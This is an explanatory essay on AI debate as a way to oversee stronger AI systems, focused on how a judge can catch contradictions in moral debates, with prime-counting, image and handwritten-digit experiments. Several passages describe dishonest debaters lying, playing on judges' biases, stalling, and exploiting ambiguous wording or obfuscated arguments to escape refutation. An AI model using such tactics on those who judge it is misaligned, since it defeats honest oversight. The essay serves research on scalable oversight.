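# Exposing inconsistency in moral debates between AI systems

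## AI debate and the difficulty of refuting a moral premise

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. In the cases that matter, the judge could not have answered the question reliably alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

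A common way to teach an AI system what people want is to have people rate its behaviour. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may not be real, in which case somebody has to point that out, and so on. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange, criticising each other's arguments until what remains is simple enough for the judge to decide.

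Many of the questions people would like to settle through AI debate are partly moral. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of asking what a person, a company or the whole world should do next. He said a good debate on that question would have to go into ethics. It is much less clear that debate works for ethical questions.

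### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

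A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so truth matters only if it helps with that. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this refutation advantage exists, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and developers could train honest systems by having them play against copies of themselves, much as DeepMind trained its Go programs. The researchers did not claim to have proved that the advantage exists. They called it an empirical question to settle separately for each setting.

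Their first illustration is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out beaches and temperatures, on the theory that strong debaters will pick the line that decides the question. A debater who abandons the line ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") admits defeat.

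A second illustration, about counting prime numbers, shows more exactly how a lie is exposed. Suppose, with smaller numbers than in the original, that Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has no time to count them but can add, and can test whether one number is prime. Alice must split her total, so she says there are 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is true, so the second must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits again, into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob again points to the second figure. After a few more rounds Alice has to maintain that 99 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by 3.

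Alice's figures added up in every round. Requiring the figures to add up narrowed down where her lie could be, but it took a test of the number 99 to expose it.

Irving and colleagues generalised the pattern in a theorem that replaces the human judge with a simple, fast algorithm. If the algorithm can only check a proposed answer, it can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably far larger and contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the judge correctly answers the last small question at the end of the argument.

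Even where such a question exists, the refutation advantage can fail for reasons unrelated to ethics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the main obstacle theorists encountered, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can sometimes easily produce an argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute.

### Cat or dog

The clearest example of refutation is a game that Irving and colleagues built for human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters can say anything and can draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the photograph they mean. Each debater may also reveal one pixel, which is the only information they cannot lie about.

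Suppose the picture shows a cat, but Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. He has now made a claim about grass as well as one about a dog. Alice replies that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around it, and there is none. Bob needs another story, and each story covers a smaller region than the last, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it.

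*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later essay on the human side of the method, includes a similar game about a puppy. The liar claims that part of the puppy's floppy ear is a cat's pointed ear. The honest player answers that the rest of the cat's head would then be where there is only brick. The liar replies that the cat is behind the bricks. The honest player says that the bricks would then make an edge at a certain spot, but that a rectangle there is all one colour. The liar resigns before either player has revealed a pixel. The threat of revealing one is enough, because a player who could expose a false claim about a colour that way, and doesn't, has in effect conceded the claim.

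In informal play the honest side usually won, but the 2019 essay treats this as weak evidence. People may be less practised at lying than a trained AI system would be. A judge can also undermine the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy when looking at a real picture and hard when inventing one. Still, there is a clear reason why lying is difficult in this game. The photograph's content was fixed before the debate began, so any false claim about one part has consequences for the neighbouring parts, which eventually lead to something the judge can check by looking.

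Debate fails when the judge has no way to check the disputed claim. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a coin flip that both debaters have seen but the judge never will. If one says heads and the other says tails, they have no useful way to continue.

### A promise to a dead man

The same five steps can be tried on a moral question. A man promised his dying father, in private, that he would give the family savings to a yacht club. The father is now dead, and the son would rather give the money to a children's hospital. May he break his promise?

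Alice answers no, because he gave his word. Bob answers yes, arguing that a promise binds only if breaking it would wrong somebody, and that breaking this one would wrong nobody. Alice says it would wrong the father, even though he will never know. Bob replies that an act can wrong a person only if that person feels its effects, which Alice denies.

Alice and Bob agree that the son made the promise, that the father is dead, that nobody else heard, and that the hospital would use the money well, so the judge has no disputed fact to inspect. In the terms of the photograph, both players have revealed every pixel, and they still disagree about whether an act can wrong a person who never feels it. The judge will vote for the player whose view seems more natural, so the result mostly reflects what the judge felt before the debate.

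Many moral disputes depend on facts, and debate is as likely to succeed there as anywhere else. If Bob had claimed that the yacht club closed last year, Alice could have shown that it didn't. But once the facts are settled, the remaining question is a *first-order moral question*, meaning one about what is right, wrong, good or bad, rather than about logic or the nature of morality.

One could argue, with some justification, that the judge's moral reaction can settle a moral debate the way a pixel settles a debate about an image, since debate is supposed to align AI systems with human values, and those values have to come from humans. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a debate as a tree of arguments in which a human answers the questions at the leaves, where the branching stops. Unlike a pixel, however, a human can be biased. Asking the same question many times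 averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct an error that goes in the same direction every time.

Identifying the liar is also harder in a moral debate. In the picture game, the *truthful debater* is easy to identify because it defends the correct answer and asserts only what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that a debater can meet one of these conditions without the other. An experimenter may assign the true answer to a model that doesn't believe it, or the false answer to a model that does, and the second model is then mistaken without lying. Their own experiments used moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no answer key, so they measured belief instead. They asked four models 300 questions five times each, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed the same after the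 rewording. This provides some evidence of what a model believes but not of which answer is correct, and even the meaning of "correct" or "mistaken" in ethics is disputed.

### What the 2018 authors doubted

Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this. After describing the cat-or-dog game, they conceded that it is "easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions" even if one believes that it works for pictures. They worried in particular about whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They had no answer, but they proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and testing whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

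A debate follows one line of argument, which may pass through a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Neither debater then has a reason to defend it. People also show *belief bias*, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already strongly believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Proposed remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, selecting and training better judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge. The 2019 essay adds that debate could make matters worse, because a judge who has an ethical bias and enjoys hearing it confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it.

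Later experiments suggest that debate can help people judge matters of fact. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known technology, and designed the experiment so that roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment with judges who held strong prior views. Debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, but the gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and only 4.7% for sceptics. So debate seems to help people least when their beliefs most need correcting. These claims also had answers on record, whereas the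 question of what the son owes his father does not.

It is hard even to test debate on moral questions, because a test needs some source of truth, as Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview. He suggested using a partial one. For example, two job applications might be identical except that one name sounds white and the other black. Nobody knows whether the applicant deserves the job, but the answer should be the same for both. If a debater can win by playing on the name, debate has failed. The test checks whether the two verdicts are consistent, without establishing which is right. It relies on the moral premise that names don't matter, which hardly anyone would dispute.

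### Facts, inferences and consistency

The job-application test suggests reconsidering what a judge can do when there are no more facts to check. There are three different things to check in a debate, and the photograph game does not separate them.

One is facts: the colour of a pixel, the wording of a definition, whether the yacht club still exists.

The judge can also often check whether an inference is valid, that is, whether its conclusion must be true if its premises are, without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute deep inside a mathematical proof, in a field the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept that one object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the first object is unique. The judge can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a left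 adjoint is. The judge can check Bob's argument about the promise in the same way. If a promise binds only when breaking it would wrong somebody, and breaking this one would wrong nobody, then the promise does not bind. The judge can accept this inference without believing either premise.

The third is whether the things a debater has said can all be true together. Suppose Alice asks Bob about a surgeon who secretly photographs a sedated patient for his own amusement. Nobody ever finds out, and the patient never feels any effect. Did he wrong her? Of course, says Bob. Bob has now put his name to three claims:

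- An act can wrong a person only if that person feels its effects.
- The surgeon's act wronged the patient.
- The patient never felt its effects.

If a debater's commitments are inconsistent, at least one of them is false. A *commitment* is a claim that a debater has asserted or conceded, and the judge can hold the debater to it for the rest of the debate. Holding debaters to what they have said matters a good deal. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues found that liars did much worse when they had to commit to a claim in advance.

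The judge can see that the three claims are inconsistent without holding any view on surgeons, promises or the dead. If the judge replaces "wrong" with the nonsense word "blick", the claims become that an act can blick a person only if she feels its effects, that the surgeon's act blicked the patient, and that she felt nothing. They still cannot all be true. Bob's argument about the promise likewise stays valid after the substitution, because validity and consistency both depend on the form of the claims. Validity can even be defined in terms of consistency, since an argument is valid exactly when its premises cannot be true together with the denial of its conclusion. The judge can check both without answering a first-order moral question, but has to answer one to decide which of the three claims Bob should give up.

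The judge can still make mistakes. Belief bias is a failure at this kind of logical task, and Irving and colleagues expected their example from mathematics to leave readers uneasy about whether people can judge in this way. In the interview, Irving hoped that comparing one statement with the next is easier than following a long chain of reasoning, but he called the matter unresolved.

Suppose, though, that the judge does it well. In the debate about primes, a judge who could only add would have found no error in Alice's figures and would have accepted her wrong answer of 26. A judge in a debate about a moral premise is often in the same position, able to check whether a debater's claims are consistent but not whether the last one is true. How much can such a judge learn about which debater is right?

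## What counts as a contradiction between moral commitments

People call many things contradictions, and a judge who can check only for consistency needs to know which of them really are. Suppose Alice and Bob are now debating whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. Bob says it isn't. By the end of the debate he has committed himself to three claims:

- U: Causing serious suffering for a trivial benefit is always wrong.
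- F: Buying factory-farmed meat causes serious suffering for a trivial benefit.
- P: Buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong.

Bob could have reached this position without being careless. He is defending P, and U is hard to deny in front of a judge. He may have conceded F after Alice described how the farms keep their pigs and pointed out that he could have eaten beans instead.

### Deriving the contradiction

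The argument from Bob's three claims to a contradiction takes five lines.

1. Last Tuesday Bob bought a pack of factory-farmed bacon.
2. F covers every such purchase, so buying this pack caused serious suffering for a trivial benefit.
3. U covers every act that does that, so buying this pack was wrong.
4. P also covers every such purchase, so buying this pack was not wrong.
5. Buying this pack was therefore both wrong and not wrong, which is impossible.

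Lines 2 to 4 each apply a general claim to a single case. A judge who has never thought about pigs can follow them, and could follow them just as well if the nonsense word "blick" replaced "wrong".

Whether this is a contradiction depends on what Bob meant. If he meant only that some purchases of factory-farmed meat cause serious suffering and that some are not wrong, he could have had different purchases in mind, and no contradiction follows. He must also use words in the same sense throughout. If "trivial" means "small" in F but "too small to justify the harm" in U, then line 3 doesn't follow from line 2. These are questions about language, and the judge can settle them without any opinion on meat.

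U, F and P form an *inconsistent set*, meaning that they cannot all be true together. It is a *minimal inconsistent set* because removing any one claim leaves two that are consistent. Someone who thinks that only human suffering counts can reject U and keep F and P. Someone who thinks that one shopper makes no difference to how many pigs a farm raises can reject F and keep U and P. A vegetarian can reject P and keep U and F. If Bob has also said that pigs are mammals, his four claims are still inconsistent, but the set is no longer minimal, because the other three are inconsistent without that claim. After a long debate Bob may have forty commitments, and a judge can use a minimal set to pick out three that conflict, but not to decide which of them Bob should give up.

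Moral commitments are in *strict contradiction* when they are inconsistent without any added premises. The judge can verify this without relying on a moral opinion. Debaters often accuse each other of contradiction in a looser sense.

### Contradictions that need another premise

The philosopher James Rachels argued against eating factory-farmed meat from a more cautious principle than U. Kumar and May report it in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* as "it is wrong to cause pain unless there is a good enough reason". Suppose that Bob accepts this principle instead of U, accepts that buying factory-farmed meat causes pain, and still holds P.

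Bob's position may look as bad as before, but it is consistent, because he may think that the pleasure of a bacon sandwich is a good enough reason. To show that he contradicts himself, Alice has to add that it isn't. This is a *bridge premise*, an extra claim that turns an apparent conflict into a strict contradiction. The judge can confirm that the contradiction follows once the premise is added, but whether the premise is true is a first-order moral question.

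The original set contained the same moral question in the word "trivial". F looks like a statement of fact, and mostly is, but by accepting it Bob also agreed that what he gets from the meat is too slight to matter much. Alice didn't need to add a bridging premise because Bob had already accepted one as part of F.

Some bridge premises are factual claims or definitions rather than moral claims. If Bob says that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and that buying this bacon was fine, the missing premise is that the bacon came from a factory farm, which can perhaps be checked on the label. If he says that buying factory-farmed meat is both wrong and permissible, the missing premise is that "permissible" means "not wrong".

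Anyone can complete a contradiction from any position by adding a bridge premise, so Alice doesn't expose a weakness in Bob's position just by doing so. For example, Bob believes that bacon is salty and that buying it is not wrong. These beliefs become inconsistent if Alice adds the premise that buying salty food is wrong. If Bob accepts the bridge premise, it becomes one of his commitments, and the judge again needs only logic. If he rejects it, Alice has found where they disagree morally but hasn't shown that he is wrong.

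### Treating like cases differently

Alice could ask Bob, without appealing to any principle, whether it would be wrong to buy meat from a farm that treated dogs as factory farms treat pigs. If Bob says it would, Alice can accuse him of inconsistency. Kumar and May suggest that many vegetarians became vegetarian by reasoning this way from their attitude to cats and dogs.

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this kind of argument *moral consistency reasoning* in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012). Their model describes how people notice that they have reacted differently to two cases between which they can see no morally relevant difference, and then revise one of the reactions. They illustrate it with a real episode, which Paulo retells in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019). Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind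 at a family's door. They began to nurse him, but the mother came to think that they had to give him up, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what a family in Oslo ought to do if he himself turned up at their door in the same state. The thought of that family surrendering Marius revolted her. Because she could see no morally relevant difference between the two cases, she changed her mind about Jan.

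One of the mother's judgments was about Jan and the other about Marius, so both could have been true and they did not strictly contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call such a pair *practically* inconsistent. As Paulo explains the test, responses to two similar cases are practically inconsistent if nobody could act on both in a single case. The mother's judgments meet this test because the family could not both shelter and surrender the same boy.

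To turn this into a strict contradiction takes two more premises, which Paulo also spells out. In Bob's case the full set is:

- Buying meat from dogs raised in those conditions would be wrong.
- Buying meat from pigs raised in those conditions is not wrong.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.
- If there is no morally relevant difference between two cases, the same moral verdict applies to both.

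Hardly anyone would dispute the fourth claim, which is close to a definition of "morally relevant". The charge of contradiction depends on the third, which is a moral claim. Pigs and dogs differ in countless ways, including their species, their looks and their history with humans. Anyone who holds that none of these differences is morally relevant is holding that none of them affects what is right or wrong. A judge who finds Bob inconsistent because there is "obviously" no relevant difference has taken Alice's side on the moral question.

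People can disagree about whether two cases are morally alike, and therefore about whether different verdicts on them are inconsistent. Most people think that they may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that they may not push a man in front of it to save the same five. These verdicts are inconsistent if only the number of deaths matters, but not if it also matters morally whether the rescuer uses the man's body to stop the trolley. A judge cannot determine by logic alone whether the two cases are morally alike.

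A debate can still make progress on the third premise, because Bob has to say which difference he thinks matters. Paulo illustrates the exchange with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins a new suit, yet they buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child far away. Someone who answers that the starving child is far away then has to consider whether distance itself matters morally. Someone else may answer that the rescuer at the pond is the only person who can help, whereas many people could help with the famine. Singer responded by adding other people around the pond who do nothing. If the rescuer still has a duty to save the child, the number of possible helpers does not explain the difference between the two cases.

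Bob might likewise say that dogs are more intelligent. Alice can reply that pigs are at least as intelligent, and the judge can look that up. If Bob then says that species itself is what matters, facts can't refute him, but Alice can test that commitment on other cases, such as an animal of some unknown species that can talk. In each round, Bob either concedes something or makes his view more specific.

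*Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) quotes Campbell and Kumar describing the cases as similar in morally relevant respects "by one's own lights". This wording suggests that the judge should check whether the accused person accepts the similarity, as Marius's mother did. The judge can verify the contradiction without a moral opinion only if Bob, and not just Alice, accepts the similarity, because all four claims are then his.

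People's sense of which cases are alike is not very stable. Kumar and May cite experiments in which people who first judged it wrong to push the man were then more likely to say that diverting the trolley was also wrong. They interpret this as consistency reasoning. *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves* points to rival explanations that don't require such reasoning, and notes that the effect was small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in one of the studies. Under either explanation, a debater who chooses which case to ask about first may influence whether there is a conflict to expose.

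### Saying one thing and doing another

Now suppose that Bob drops P. He holds U and F, agrees that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, and buys a ham sandwich during the break. Alice would surely mention the purchase, but it is an action rather than a claim, and Bob's claims are still consistent with each other.

To derive a contradiction from it, Alice would need the premise that nobody does what they believe to be wrong. That premise is psychological rather than moral, and it is false, because people act against their principles from habit, hunger and weakness of will. Kumar and May review studies finding that professional ethicists are no better than other academics at returning library books or answering students' emails (eating meat is the one notable exception). An ethicist's overdue book is not a good reason to conclude that their theory of promises is false.

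Kumar and May remark that behaviour, especially when it requires sacrifice, is often better evidence than speech of what people believe. So Bob's sandwich gives the judge some reason to doubt his sincerity, which is half of what makes a debater truthful. It is not evidence about the other half, whether his answer is correct. The judge needs no moral opinion to establish that Bob bought the sandwich, and can use a little psychology to guess what he believes. The nearest equivalent for an AI debater might be condemning factory farming in the debate while recommending pork recipes to its users.

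### Duties that other duties outweigh

Some pairs of commitments sound like strict contradictions but are not. The oldest example is in Plato's *Republic*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with it. Cephalus proposes that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. A debater who agrees with both of them appears to hold both that one ought to return the weapon and that one ought not to.

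W. D. Ross gave the standard explanation of this in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He distinguished a *prima facie* duty, which counts in favour of an act but which a weightier duty can override, from what a person ought to do all things considered. The borrower has a prima facie duty to return the weapon and a stronger one to prevent a killing, so all things considered he ought to keep it. The first duty is still real, and he may owe his friend an explanation, but the two statements do not contradict each other because "ought" means something different in each.

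The judge therefore has to establish which kind of claim a debater made before finding them inconsistent. U contains the word "always", which rules out Ross's solution. If Bob had said only that causing serious suffering for a trivial benefit counts against an act, he could also have held F and P, provided he thought something else counted in favour of buying the meat. The judge might think this a poor defence, but it would be consistent.

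### Dilemmas and the logic of obligation

Ross's distinction helps when one duty outweighs the other. In a genuine moral dilemma, neither duty outweighs the other, and a person does something wrong whatever they do. Many hard choices are not dilemmas in this sense. For example, *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) excludes the choice among several equally needy people when nobody can help them all and none has a particular claim to help, since disappointing some of them is sad but not wrong.

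A dilemma is also different from treating like cases differently. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could either stay and look after his mother or leave to join the Free French. Paulo argues that the student was not practically inconsistent, because the two options were not relevantly alike and he could reasonably feel the pull of both. Unlike Marius's mother, whose difficulty came from her own two judgments, the student faced a difficulty that came from his circumstances.

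But are dilemmas possible at all, or does anyone who believes in one contradict themselves? Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, normally includes an axiom that rules them out. If O(A) stands for "one ought to do A", the axiom is:

not both O(A) and O(not-A)

On this principle, nobody is obliged both to do and not to do the same thing. The usual argument for it combines two other principles. Fives (2024) sets them out using the case of Agamemnon, who in Greek legend has to sacrifice his daughter for the sake of his fleet.

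1. Suppose that Agamemnon ought to sacrifice his daughter.
2. Suppose that he also ought not to sacrifice her.
3. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, that person ought to do both. This is the *agglomeration principle*. So Agamemnon ought to sacrifice her and not sacrifice her.
4. If a person ought to do something, that person can do it. So Agamemnon can sacrifice her and not sacrifice her.
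5. He can't.

Bernard Williams, in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), accepted that the principles lead to this result, and he rejected agglomeration. It fails for other evaluative words. It may be sensible to take the job in Oslo and sensible to take the job in Lisbon, but not sensible to take both. Williams also thought that a clash between two obligations was more like a clash between desires than one between beliefs. People who discover that two of their beliefs can't both be true have a reason to doubt at least one of them, but people who discover that two of their desires can't both be satisfied may keep both and regret the one they didn't satisfy. Agamemnon, likewise, could act for the best and still rightly feel that he had wronged his daughter.

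Giving up agglomeration altogether also means losing inferences that seem valid. Someone who ought to feed the dog and ought to lock the door presumably ought to do both, but this doesn't follow without the principle. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but calls this solution too crude, and proposes that two obligations combine only when the person can fulfil both. That would keep the inference about the dog and the door and still block line 3 for Agamemnon. Whether agglomeration is dropped or restricted, somebody who believes that Agamemnon's dilemma was real also has to give up the axiom itself, since lines 1 and 2 violate it directly.

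"Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), by Ruth Barcan Marcus, defines a set of moral principles as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them, according to PhilArchive's summary. Marcus compared a moral code to a simple card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones. These rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent because the cards might fall so that no such pair ever comes up. In the same way, "keep your promises" and "protect your children" can sometimes conflict without making the moral code that contains them incoherent.

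Her test is lenient. If it requires only that nobody breaks a rule, then "always return borrowed weapons" and "never return borrowed weapons" pass together, because nobody breaks either rule in a world where nobody borrows weapons. The definition probably also needs to require that situations where the rules apply actually arise. It is still a useful caution for a judge, because showing that a debater's principles conflict in one situation does not show that they are inconsistent as a set.

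Bob's claims are contradictory even if moral dilemmas exist. A believer in dilemmas can say that an act is wrong and that failing to do it would be wrong too. But Bob's three claims imply that buying the bacon was wrong and that it was *not* wrong, and Williams's argument offers no way to accept both a claim and its denial. The deontic axiom matters when a debater says "he ought to" and "he ought not to", because the judge needs it as a bridge premise, and a contested one, to get from "he ought to" to "it is not the case that he ought not to". Anyone who translates a debater's moral claims into deontic logic to look for contradictions, as Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum did with language models in *Incoherent by Design* (2026), has to decide whether to treat dilemmas as mistakes.

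### If moral claims express attitudes

An inconsistent set is a set of claims that cannot all be true. Expressivists doubt that moral claims are the kind of thing that can be true. In the simplest version of their view, someone who says that buying meat is wrong is expressing disapproval of the purchase, much as a football crowd does by booing, rather than describing it. Boos are neither true nor false, so on this view the definition doesn't explain what is wrong with accepting U, F and P together.

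An expressivist may answer that the attitudes clash, but it is hard to say which attitude Bob expresses with P, the claim that buying factory-farmed meat is not wrong. It can't be a mere lack of disapproval, because someone who has never considered the question lacks disapproval too. It also can't be disapproval of *not* buying meat, because that would mean thinking that vegetarians do wrong. The expressivist could introduce a further attitude, such as tolerance, and say that nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. But this asserts the inconsistency without explaining it, and people often have two different attitudes to one object, such as fear and admiration, without being inconsistent.

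Mark Schroeder worked out one reply in *Being For* (2008). Believing that it is raining clashes with believing that it isn't because both involve the same attitude, belief, towards contents that can't both be true. Schroeder looked for a moral attitude with that structure and called it being for. To think that buying meat is wrong is to be for blaming people for buying it. To think that it is not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them for it. Bob would then have the same attitude towards two incompatible things, and his moral views would clash in the same way as beliefs do.

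One difficulty with this reply is that F is mostly a statement of fact. The contradiction depends on combining F with U, so the theory has to explain how a belief and an attitude can together conflict with another attitude. Schroeder tried treating ordinary belief as a kind of "being for" as well. He was frank about the problems this would create, and ended up doubting that expressivism was true.

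Expressivists generally want to keep ordinary moral reasoning, so they accept the five-line argument about Bob's bacon and disagree only about why it works. A judge can still use the argument, but might have to reword the verdict from "at least one of these claims is false" to "nobody can coherently hold all three". Many expressivists now think even this change is unnecessary, because they hold that calling a moral claim true is just endorsing it.

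## How a debater is held to commitments and a contradiction is checked

In a real debate, Bob makes claims U, F and P at different times, among dozens of others. Once he sees what Alice is trying to show, he has a strong reason to word the remaining claims loosely. Five things must happen for Alice to show the judge a contradiction.

1. Bob makes claims that are definite enough to conflict.
2. Somebody records them, in wording that Bob accepts.
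3. The debate has rules about when Bob may take a claim back and what it costs him.
4. Alice picks out a few recorded claims that she says cannot all be true, ideally a minimal inconsistent set.
5. She derives the contradiction from them in steps the judge can follow.

The five-line argument about Bob's bacon covered only the last of these. Most of the difficulty and most of Bob's chances to escape the contradiction come earlier.

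### Keeping a record

The philosopher Charles Hamblin worked out how to keep such a record in *Fallacies* (1970). He described conversations as games with rules about what each player may say next, and gave each player a *commitment store*, a list of the claims the player must currently answer for. Every move changes the stores in a fixed way. When a player asserts something, it enters their own store, and in one of Hamblin's games it also enters the other player's store unless that player objects immediately.

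A commitment in this sense need not be a belief. If Bob concedes F just to save time, F still goes into his commitment store. According to Walton, a specialist in informal logic, Hamblin saw commitment as something others infer from what a person says and does in a conversation, rather than as a state of mind. Walton and Johnson contrast this view with philosophy's dominant account of rationality, which starts from an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Hamblin's approach suits AI debate because a judge can read what a model said without knowing what it believes.

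In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed a mathematical model in which debaters can only reveal individual facts about the world. They listed commitments among the things a more realistic model would need. They wrote that a debater can be caught if its claim conflicts with its own answer or its earlier commitments, or if the claim is specific enough for the judge to check directly. In a moral debate, the judge often cannot check a claim directly, which leaves the two kinds of conflict.

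Kovařík and Carey also wanted *effect rules*, which specify how each new argument changes the debaters' commitments. Suppose Bob says, "Fine, for the sake of argument, pigs suffer terribly." Without an effect rule for that phrase, Alice will treat F as half conceded and Bob will say he conceded nothing. They suggested modelling the connections between claims as a Bayesian network, a diagram of statements joined by probabilities, but warned that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. They left these ideas for future work and proved no results about them.

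### Taking a claim back

Suppose Bob may withdraw any claim at any time without penalty. Alice gets him to concede F and builds an argument on it, and Bob withdraws F just before she finishes. She starts again from another concession, and he withdraws that one too. At least one of Hamblin's games allows this, because a player can declare "no commitment" to a claim. But if withdrawals were banned completely, Bob would have to defend a careless remark for the rest of the debate, even after Alice had convinced him that it was false.

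Krabbe (2001) expanded on a solution he and Douglas Walton proposed in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which is to make the rules for retraction depend on the type of conversation and the type of commitment. Asserting a claim is different from merely conceding it, and "light-side" commitments, which are open, are different from "dark-side" commitments, which a speaker holds without having voiced them. Krabbe recommends a complex conversation whose parts have different retraction rules.

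In the debate about meat, both sides might revise their claims freely while they set out their positions. The judge would then freeze the record before either side alleged a contradiction. After that, Bob could still withdraw F, but he would have to do so openly and would lose any of his arguments that relied on it. His answer to the main question would follow a stricter rule, since in the 2018 proposal a debater who switches answers loses.

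### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues measured how much it helps to fix a claim in advance. Their judge was a neural network trained to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge had four pixels, or six in another version. All the pixels were genuine, so a player could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. One player was honest and the other lied. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each player's moves, trying 10,000 continuations each time with full access to the judge.

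In one condition, the liar had to name a false digit before play began and won if the judge rated that digit more likely than the true one. In the other, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie not fixed | Honest player wins, lie fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
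| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These win rates average over which player moved first. With four pixels and no fixed lie, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved last, but only 51.0% when the liar did. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 86.7% of games when it moved last and 83.8% when the liar did. The smaller gap suggests that moving last had helped the liar mainly by letting it fit the lie to the pixels already showing.

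Without a fixed claim, the liar won on any wrong guess by the judge, even a digit it had never aimed for, as if it could wait for the verdict and then say it had meant that digit all along. A debater who has to argue explicitly for something has less freedom, so the gap between the two conditions probably overstates how much a rule against changing one's story would help. The condition with a fixed lie was also generous to the liar, because the researchers tried all nine false digits on each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

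No player in this experiment pointed out a contradiction. The experiment supports committing debaters to their claims early in a game where the judge can rely on every pixel. It does not show what happens when the evidence against a debater is another of its own claims.

### Questioning copies of a debater

People find it hard to pin down an evasive debater. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, in which human debaters argued about tricky physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. In the early, free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or steer the conversation towards the strongest part of the false argument. In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater stalled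 by asking what "varying" meant, and added a new question to regain control.

Stricter formats revealed the deeper problem of ambiguity. In one of the team's examples, which resembles the earlier debate about primes, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the range does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 has been counted twice. If "between" excludes 5, the range contains only one prime. Each reading breaks a different part of the argument, so the debater waits to see which part the opponent attacks and then picks the reading under which that part holds.

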